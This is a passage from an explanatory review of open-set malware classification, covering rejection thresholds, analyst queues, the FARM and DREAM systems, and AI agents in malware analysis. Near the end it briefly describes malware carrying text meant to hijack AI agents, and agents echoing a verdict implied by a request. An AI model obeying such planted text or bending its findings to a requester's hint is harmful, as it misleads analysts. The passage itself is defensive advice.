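Their explanation is that more accurate classifiers also tend to have better-calibrated confidence, which makes low confidence a more reliable warning. But calibration concerns only known classes, so a well-calibrated classifier can still give a confident answer for an input from an unknown class.

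Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) report an apparent counterexample, using photographs of aircraft, in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. When they replaced an older image encoder, ResNet50, with the stronger DINOv2, the share of known images that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%. Among unknown images with a confidence of at least 90%, the share accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%.

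The second pair of figures does not show that the stronger encoder ranks unknown images worse, because the measure covers only the unknown images an encoder is confident about, and that set differs between encoders. Suppose the system accepts 50 of the 100 unknown images that one encoder is confident about, and nine of the ten that another is confident about. The second encoder has a higher acceptance rate, 90% compared with 50%, but produces fewer confident mistakes, nine compared with 50.

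The comparison also used default thresholds and did not hold the rejection rate for known images constant. With DINOv2, the default threshold rejected 47.5% of known images. At a threshold that rejected 69.8%, the share of confidently classified unknown images that were accepted fell from 86.9% to 32.6%. Chen and colleagues reduced it to 7.1% by also checking whether an image lay near training examples of its predicted class, along with other tests. But the system still rejected 69.8% of known images, which few operators would tolerate.

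The aircraft result shows that a stronger encoder can still leave many confident errors when unknown classes resemble known ones. Vaze and colleagues also found that similarity makes the task harder. On ImageNet, choosing unknown classes similar to the known ones lowered AUROC by five to six percentage points, about ten times the effect of increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000. More accurate networks still did better on these harder classes.

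### Class separation and the limits of accuracy

In their traffic study, Sharma and colleagues measured class separation, which is the average cosine similarity between flows of the same class minus the average between flows of different classes. Across five versions of their network, greater separation tended to go with worse rejection, with a correlation of −0.88 between separation and the AUROC of rejection. They did not show that the more accurate versions rejected worse.

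In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that image networks with greater class separation were more accurate on their original task but had features that were less useful for other tasks. Such a network may have suppressed details that could identify a new class, as Rabinowitz and colleagues proposed.

Sharma and colleagues instead argue from geometry that spreading known classes over the sphere of possible directions leaves less empty space for unknown flows. This is hard to accept as it stands. In 256 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0, give or take 0.06, with any given prototype, so a few widely spaced prototypes leave almost all of the sphere empty. However, new flows do not land at random. A network that has learned only the differences between known classes may push them towards one of those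 classes by suppressing other details.

Other experiments found that separation helps:

- *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix* (2022) fixes the directions of the known classes as far apart as possible, and this improved the detection of unfamiliar images.
- Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found better detection when each class shrank towards a single point and the classes spread apart, although the features then generalised less well.
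- Zhang and colleagues added a term to RPM-Net that tightens classes and separates them. AUROC rose from 0.960 to 0.974 on CICIDS2017 and from 0.868 to 0.885 on UNSW-NB15.

The correlation of −0.88 comes from only five networks, and the p-values for the correlations between separation and the two rejection measures are between about 0.05 and 0.08. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the networks also differed in ways other than separation. The correlation is a reason to test the effect of separation on each system, but it does not yet establish a general rule.

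The choice of score may account for some of the disagreement. Unknown images tend to produce shorter embeddings than known ones. Vaze and colleagues got better results from the highest raw score than from softmax, and the raw score preserves this difference in length. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that scores sensitive to length did consistently well in large tests. The cosine rule ignores length. If extra training moved the signs of novelty from an embedding's direction to its length, the cosine rule would get worse even though the embedding still contained the information. Nobody seems to have tested this on the traffic data.

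Accuracy also predicts detection less well once it is already high. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of the same image network using 21 detection methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to roughly the level of an ordinarily trained network, then declined very slightly (a rank correlation of −0.08). In the Lycos2017 test, every method named at least 99.4% of known flows correctly, so accuracy varied too little to predict much of the difference in AUROC, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.97.

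Across the four anonymity networks, a higher known-class score also didn't mean better separation of unknown services. FreeNet had the highest score and no gap in confidence between known and unknown services, whereas Tor had the lowest score and the largest gap. The networks carry different services, so this doesn't show that higher accuracy reduced the gap. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), models that classify whole images tended to handle unknown objects better when they performed better on known ones. This relationship wasn't clear for models that locate objects within images, where the best detector of known objects was the worst at handling unknown ones.

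Better accuracy on known families is therefore a sensible first aim for a classifier as weak as the one in the call-graph test. Once a classifier names 99% of known traffic correctly, only a test with withheld classes can show how well it rejects new ones. An operator can also use separate models to reject and name flows. Wilkie and colleagues used CLOSR to reject flows and the Siamese network to name them, and the pair kept CLOSR's AUROC of 0.974 and the Siamese network's accuracy of 99.77%.

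## After rejection: analysts, queues and new classes

After a classifier rejects a file, someone still has to identify it. If the file belongs to a new family, the classifier has to learn that family before it can label the next member.

### The cost of holding and the cost of labelling

*TESSERACT* distinguishes quarantine cost from labelling cost. Quarantine cost is the number of files the classifier rejects, which wait until somebody checks them. Labelling cost is the number of files analysts label for the classifier to learn from. The table shows both for Drebin, the Android malware detector, over a 24-month test.

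| Strategy | Apps labelled | Apps quarantined | Average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.577 |
| Reject uncertain predictions | 0 | 10,283 | 0.717 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% and retrain | 709 | 0 | 0.708 |
| Label the most uncertain 10% and retrain | 7,189 | 0 | 0.796 |
| Label everything and retrain | 71,988 | 0 | 0.818 |

Rejection and labelling 1% of the apps seem to do about equally well, but their scores probably cover different apps. The rejection score presumably leaves out the 10,283 quarantined apps, as in Transcend's tests, while the labelling score covers every app.

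The zero under "labelled" leaves out any later checking of quarantined apps. If analysts eventually checked them all, they would label more apps than the 10% strategy requires, and the classifier would learn nothing unless someone retrained it on the results. Rejection also lowered the F1 score of MaMaDroid, a detector based on sequences of function calls, from 0.317 to 0.280, even though it quarantined 3,595 apps.

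Not every rejected item needs an analyst. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a website looking for fake accounts could ask the owners of confidently flagged accounts for proof of identity, and the owners of doubtful ones only to solve a CAPTCHA. A security team could similarly run doubtful files on an isolated machine first, although this may not reveal a file's family.

### Where the figure of 80 labels a day comes from

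Barbero and colleagues expected their system to reject about 20 apps a day, which they judged manageable because a company can label an estimated 80 a day. *TESSERACT* also attributes this estimate for "an average company" to a 2015 study, but that study did not measure any company's capacity.

In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) tested a detector with a budget of 80 reviews a day, on a sample of about 1,200 files a day. They simulated human reviewers by revealing labels based on antivirus scans from at least eight months after a file first appeared. With no reviews, the detector caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Ten reviews a day raised this to 77% and 80 raised it to 89%, which is roughly where the benefit levelled off. The simulated reviewers only had to decide whether a file was malicious,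 which is easier than naming its family.

Full analysis is far slower. *Network-based Analysis and Classification of Malware using Behavioral Artifacts Ordering* (2019), which draws on the work of analysts at the internet company Verisign, also gives an average of ten hours for an unfamiliar file. At that rate, 80 files would take 100 analysts an eight-hour day. A team could reach 80 a day only if it gave quick verdicts or most of the files were easy.

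More recent work doesn't give a better estimate of analyst capacity. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) leaves weekly capacity as a setting to choose before testing. Its main dataset has 45,000 Windows files a week. Rejecting 5% of them would produce a queue of 2,250, while 80 labels a day, seven days a week, would cover 560.

The size of the research sample matters just as much in the Android comparison. Barbero and colleagues' collection has about 142 apps a day, of which their system rejected 26. An app store with ten times as many apps and the same rejection rate would have about 265 rejections a day, over three times the assumed capacity.

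### Which rejected files an analyst reaches

In the earlier example, the system rejects 650 of 10,000 files, and 160 of the 650 belong to a new family. Suppose these are one day's files and the team can review 80 a day. If the team reviews them in random order, the 80 would include about 20 files from the new family. The other 570 rejected files stay in the queue, and if every day is the same, the backlog reaches 5,700 files after ten days. A file that joins the back of the queue then waits about 71 days.

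Reviewing the files with the highest rejection scores first should help. How much it helps depends on the order of the files above the threshold, and neither coverage nor unknown recall measures that order. The third column below assumes that the scores of known and new files follow bell curves of equal width, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

| Files reviewed | New files, random order | New files, bell-curve scores | New files, perfect ranking |
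|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 80 | 20 | 64 | 80 |
| 200 | 49 | 110 | 160 |
| 650 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

Ranking more than triples the number of files from new families that the team reaches with 80 reviews. Ranking makes no difference if the team can review the whole queue. It can do worse than random order if changed files from known families get the highest scores, as some did in CADE's test on Windows malware. If 80 such files came first, the team would see no new family that day.

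The number of new files found is not always the best measure of success. All 160 here come from one family, so an analyst who recognises the first few has learned most of what matters. If the 200 unknown files in the stream came instead from 50 families with four files each, an analyst who reviewed 80 files at random would see only about 17 of the families.

Grouping similar files before review can save a lot of this work. Joyce and colleagues describe cluster labelling, in which an analyst examines one file per group and gives its label to the rest. If the 160 new files formed a single group, ten hours of analysis might cover all of them. But mislabelling the examined file, or grouping two families together, would produce many wrong labels.

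### A burst of files from a new family

An operator can fix either the rejection threshold or the number of files to reject. On an ordinary day, both methods may reject the same 650 files. Suppose a new family then spreads quickly and accounts for 2,000 of the next 10,000 files.

With a fixed threshold, the system still rejects 5% of known files (400) and 80% of new ones (1,600). The queue grows from 650 files to 2,000, which is 25 days of work at 80 files a day. The analysts are overwhelmed, but they can see that something has happened, and most of the new files are in quarantine.

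With a fixed quota, the queue stays at 650. Under the same bell-curve assumption, about 638 of these files come from the new family, and the system releases the family's other 1,362 files under old names. Unknown recall falls from 80% to 32%, even though the classifier and its scores haven't changed. An operator who watches only the length of the queue would not notice the drop. On a day with no new files, the quota rejects too many known files, 650 where the threshold would reject 500.

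A threshold warns of a new family only if its files score high enough. If it catches only 20% of the family, it sends 400 files from the same burst to the queue and lets 1,600 through.

The operator can avoid part of this problem by using a threshold to decide which files to hold and a daily budget to decide which of them to review. A burst then lengthens the wait instead of releasing more files. However, legitimate software may also spend weeks in quarantine.

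### How FARM turns rejected files into a new class

In *FARM* (January 2026), Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón build their earlier triplet autoencoder into a system that also learns the Windows malware families it rejects.

FARM starts with the same kind of features as BODMAS, 2,381 numbers per file, and drops those that hardly vary. An encoder compresses the remaining 1,830 into a code of 32 numbers. Training uses triplets of files: an anchor $a$, another file $p$ from the same family and a file $n$ from a different family. The loss for each triplet is

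$$\max\{0,\;D(a,p)-D(a,n)+\alpha\},$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between two codes and $\alpha$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, a triplet with distances of 2.0 to the same family and 2.5 to the other adds 0.5 to the loss. Once the second distance reaches 3.0, it adds nothing. As in CADE, a decoder also learns to rebuild each file from its code.

The system then finds clusters within each known family using DBSCAN, which does not need the number of clusters in advance. DBSCAN first finds files that have at least a minimum number of neighbours within a set radius. It joins these files into one cluster when they lie within that radius of each other, adds any other files within that radius of them, and treats the rest as noise. As in the earlier system, each cluster has its own centre.

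Each cluster also gets its own distance threshold, which the researchers call dynamic and define in two ways. When describing the method, they keep the earlier system's rule, the distance to the farthest file in the cluster, but when describing the experiments, they use the average distance plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The choice could matter a good deal. If the distances average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the multiple is 3, the second rule gives a threshold of 3.2. A single training file at a distance of 5 would raise the first rule's threshold to 5.

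A new file gets the name of the nearest cluster if it lies within that cluster's threshold. Otherwise, FARM handles it as follows:

1. It puts the rejected file in a buffer.
2. Once the buffer holds ten files, it runs DBSCAN on them, and again after each new arrival.
3. When at least ten files form a cluster, it averages their codes to make a prototype, which represents the new class.
4. It gives the new class's name to later files that lie nearest to this prototype.
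5. After collecting at least 100 files for the class, it retrains the encoder on the old and new data and recalculates all clusters and thresholds.

The third step is few-shot adaptation, which means learning a class from a handful of examples without retraining the encoder. It can be quick when a family arrives in large numbers, but it can't help with families that never produce ten similar files, such as the many tiny ones in Bai and colleagues' Android collection.

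### FARM before and after labelling

FARM's tests use 16 families from BenchMFC, a collection of over 223,000 unpacked Windows malware files from 526 families, gathered between 2012 and 2022. Eight of the 16 are known, and each has 500 early files for training and validation and 500 later files to test how FARM handles change. The other eight are absent from training and have 500 files each.

Before anyone labelled the new families, FARM rejected 84% of their files and 32% of the later files from known families. In the stream of 10,000 files with 200 unknown, these rates would give a queue of about 3,300 files, of which 168, or 5%, would be from new families. This estimate is pessimistic because a normal stream would also contain known files that had changed less.

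Many of the known files were still worth rejecting. FARM's nearest cluster belonged to the wrong family for 587 of the 1,277 files it rejected, compared with 157 of the 2,723 it accepted. Rejection therefore cut the error rate on the later files from 18.6% to 5.8%, at 68% coverage. FARM detected likely errors fairly well, but if its rejections are read as signs of new families, all 1,277 were false alarms. The 5.8% is also an average, and FARM did badly on the family simda, where it accepted 245 later files and misnamed 104 of them.

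FARM's better-known results are an average F1 score of 0.85 with few-shot adaptation and 0.94 after retraining. Both scores measure how well FARM names a new family's files once that family has been added to the classifier, not whether FARM would have detected the family as new. The table compares the share of each family's files that FARM rejected at the start with the share it later named correctly.

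| New family | Rejected before labelling | Named correctly, with prototype | Named correctly, after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| hupigon | 93% | 63% | 72% |
| imali | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| lydra | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| onlinegames | 96% | 77% | 96% |
| virut | 86% | 73% | 69% |
| vobfus | 20% | 45% | 98% |
| wannacry | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| zlob | 83% | 77% | 90% |
| Average | 84% | 78% | 89% |

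The later scores would be a misleading measure of detection. After retraining, FARM named 98% of vobfus files correctly, but at the start it had accepted 80% of them as members of known families. When the researchers retrained the encoder without fareit and zbot, the two known families that vobfus resembles and often installs, vobfus formed a separate cluster. With both in the training data, FARM rejected only 98 of the 500 vobfus files, so the prototype had to collect the rest of the 100 needed for retraining.

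By contrast, FARM rejected nearly all of the Hupigon files, but a single prototype then captured only 63% of them, perhaps because the family is too varied for one average to represent.

CADE detected 96% of new files with a precision of 64%, while FARM detected 84% with a precision of 84%. FARM's F1 score was higher, at 0.83 against 0.77, but a team with spare capacity to check false alarms might still prefer CADE because it missed far fewer new files.

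### The decision FARM's tests leave out

When a cluster forms in the buffer, someone has to decide whether it is a new family or a new version of an old one. FARM creates a class for a new family and adds the prototype to the existing class for a changed one. Adding prototypes this way raised the average F1 score on later files from 0.90 to 0.95. But in the experiments, the dataset already determines which case applies, because one experiment contains only changed files from known families and the other introduces one new family at a time.

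A working buffer would mix all of these. With the queue of 650 files, it would hold 490 known files and the 160 new ones, and the first cluster of ten might well be an old trojan in a new packer. If FARM treated that cluster as a new family, it would split the trojan's existing family in two. An analyst would have to examine at least some of the ten files to prevent this.

Several new families may also arrive together. In a separate test, FARM had to tell new families apart using a few labelled files from each:

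| Labelled files per family | Accuracy, three new families | Accuracy, eight new families |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 78.8% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 76.8% |
| 20 | 88.4% | 77.8% |

Ten labels per family work nearly as well as 20, which supports the choice of ten for the buffer. With eight families, though, almost a quarter of the answers are still wrong, and this test doesn't even include the known families as possible answers.

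Retraining could make such errors permanent. FARM uses its own prototype to gather the files for retraining, and no analyst checks them individually. In the tests this was fairly safe, because about 97% of the files that received a new family's name belonged to that family. The share would be lower if the new family were rare compared with the known files around it. DroidEvolver, the Android detector, also updates itself using its own predictions. In tests by Barbero and colleagues, it held up against drift for 20 months and then deteriorated as wrong labels led to worse updates, which produced more wrong labels. Checking a random sample of the files before each retraining would take little effort and help guard against this.

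### Explanations that analysts can correct

FARM's prototype shows an analyst which files belong together but not what they do. CADE lists the features that make a file unusual, but these can be hard to interpret. DREAM, the Android system built by He and colleagues, describes files by their behaviour, such as stealing private data, sending text messages or demanding a ransom.

DREAM is also built around an autoencoder, but it is trained so that some of the numbers in each code indicate whether particular behaviours are present. An analyst who receives a rejected file can correct both the predicted family and the list of behaviours, for example by labelling the file as GhostCtrl and marking remote control and ransom as present. DREAM then uses both corrections to update the classifier and the drift detector together.

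He and colleagues measured effort by the number of files analysts would have to label. The table gives accuracy after an update on the Drebin collection, using Drebin's features, with one family withheld from the original training.

| Files labelled | Ordinary retraining | DREAM |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 16.8% | 77.8% |
| 20 | 49.7% | 90.5% |
| 40 | 84.9% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 97.3% |

DREAM reached 90% accuracy with 20 labels, while ordinary retraining needed 100. However, ordinary retraining was a weak baseline at small budgets. Yang and colleagues' classifier had averaged 62% on the same eight families without being trained on the new one, so a retraining update that leaves accuracy at 16.8% must have made the classifier worse at identifying the families it was already trained on. This is probably because both methods restart the classifier's final layer from random values, and ten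 files are too few to train it again. An operator would do better to keep the old classifier than to use that update. DREAM's gain was also much smaller in some other settings. With MaMaDroid's features on the newer Malradar collection, 100 labels gave 82.9% accuracy for DREAM and 81.1% for ordinary retraining.

Counting files also leaves out the time spent on each one, so an 80% cut in files does not mean an 80% cut in hours. Checking a family name and ten behaviours takes longer than checking the name alone. In these experiments, the behaviour labels for Malradar came from published threat reports on each family, which a new family might not have yet.

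The extra information made DREAM less sensitive to labelling mistakes. With 50 labelled files, 10% of them labelled wrongly, it was 95.9% accurate, compared with 77.2% for ordinary retraining.

### Ranking by danger instead of novelty

After a break-in, an investigator may care more about whether a file is malicious than whether its family is new. The framework Alharbi and Syed proposed in November 2026 ranks each week's files by their estimated probability of being malicious. It also flags files with a rejection test like Transcend's, but the flag doesn't change a file's rank. If the detector gives a flagged file from a new family a low probability of being malicious, the file could rank too low for anyone to read it.

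Alharbi and Syed have published the design and the test plan but no results. The plan measures investigators' effort more directly than an F1 score does, using the share of malware they would find within a fixed weekly capacity and the share of the list they would have to review to find 90% of the malware.

The first measure depends heavily on how common malware is. Half of the 45,000 weekly files in the dataset are malicious, so even with a perfect ranking, 560 reviews would cover only 2.5% of the malware. The plan also includes a more realistic mix of one malicious file to about 55 benign ones. That mix has about 409 malicious files a week, few enough for 560 reviews to cover them all if the ranking is perfect.

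The framework also checks whether the explanation for a high score makes sense. It translates the features behind the score into behaviours and compares them with the behaviours recorded for the file. If $M$ is the first set and $R$ the second, the consistency score is

$$\frac{2|M\cap R|}{|M|+|R|}.$$

If the first set has three behaviours, the second has five and they share two, the score is 0.5. Alharbi and Syed plan to test whether low scores indicate wrong decisions. They warn that a high score only makes an explanation plausible, because the recorded behaviours come from automatic tools and may also be wrong.

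### Sharing the work with AI agents

AI agents now do part of the analysis. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) describes two ways to divide the work. An agent can plan the analysis, run the tools and interpret their output, or an analyst can plan it and share the other steps with the agent. In both cases the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Suitable tasks for an agent include decoding hidden text, explaining code, and drafting reports and detection rules.

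If an agent did all but two hours of a ten-hour analysis, an analyst could finish five times as many files. Checking would then limit capacity, and eighty full analyses a day would still need 20 analysts. Zeltser gives practical advice but no measurements, so the real saving may be larger or smaller.

An agent may adopt a verdict implied by the wording of a request, so Zeltser recommends describing the sample neutrally and hiding earlier reports. This matters for new families because an analyst who passes on a rejected file with the note "closest match: Zeus" may get back an argument that it is Zeus. It would be safer to ask what the code does, then compare the answer with known families. The analyst should also check that each finding comes from the sample itself, and that the report doesn't list a crashed tool as having found nothing.

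Malware may also contain text written to hijack an AI agent that reads it, so Zeltser advises running the agent in an isolated lab and requiring approval before it uploads files or runs the malware.

### What attackers gain from the queue

Attackers have a reason to make new malware resemble a known class, because it is then less likely to reach an analyst. How much this helps them depends on the class. Malware classified as harmless software may go unnoticed, while malware classified as an old trojan is still blocked, though defenders may respond to the wrong threat.

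Attackers can also do the reverse and send large numbers of strange but unimportant files. If 1,000 such files joined the queue of 650, a team that reviewed 80 at random would reach about eight files from the new family instead of 20. Ranking by novelty could reduce that number further, since the decoys might take all the top places. Grouping near-identical files would help against copied decoys, but less against decoys that differ from one another.

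Attackers can also try to poison a system that learns from its queue, because the files they submit may become training data. Poisoning is outside the scope of the work by He and colleagues, and Alharbi and Syed do not plan to test resistance to manipulation. DREAM did well with wrong labels in a test of labelling noise, but an attacker would choose the errors that do the most damage.
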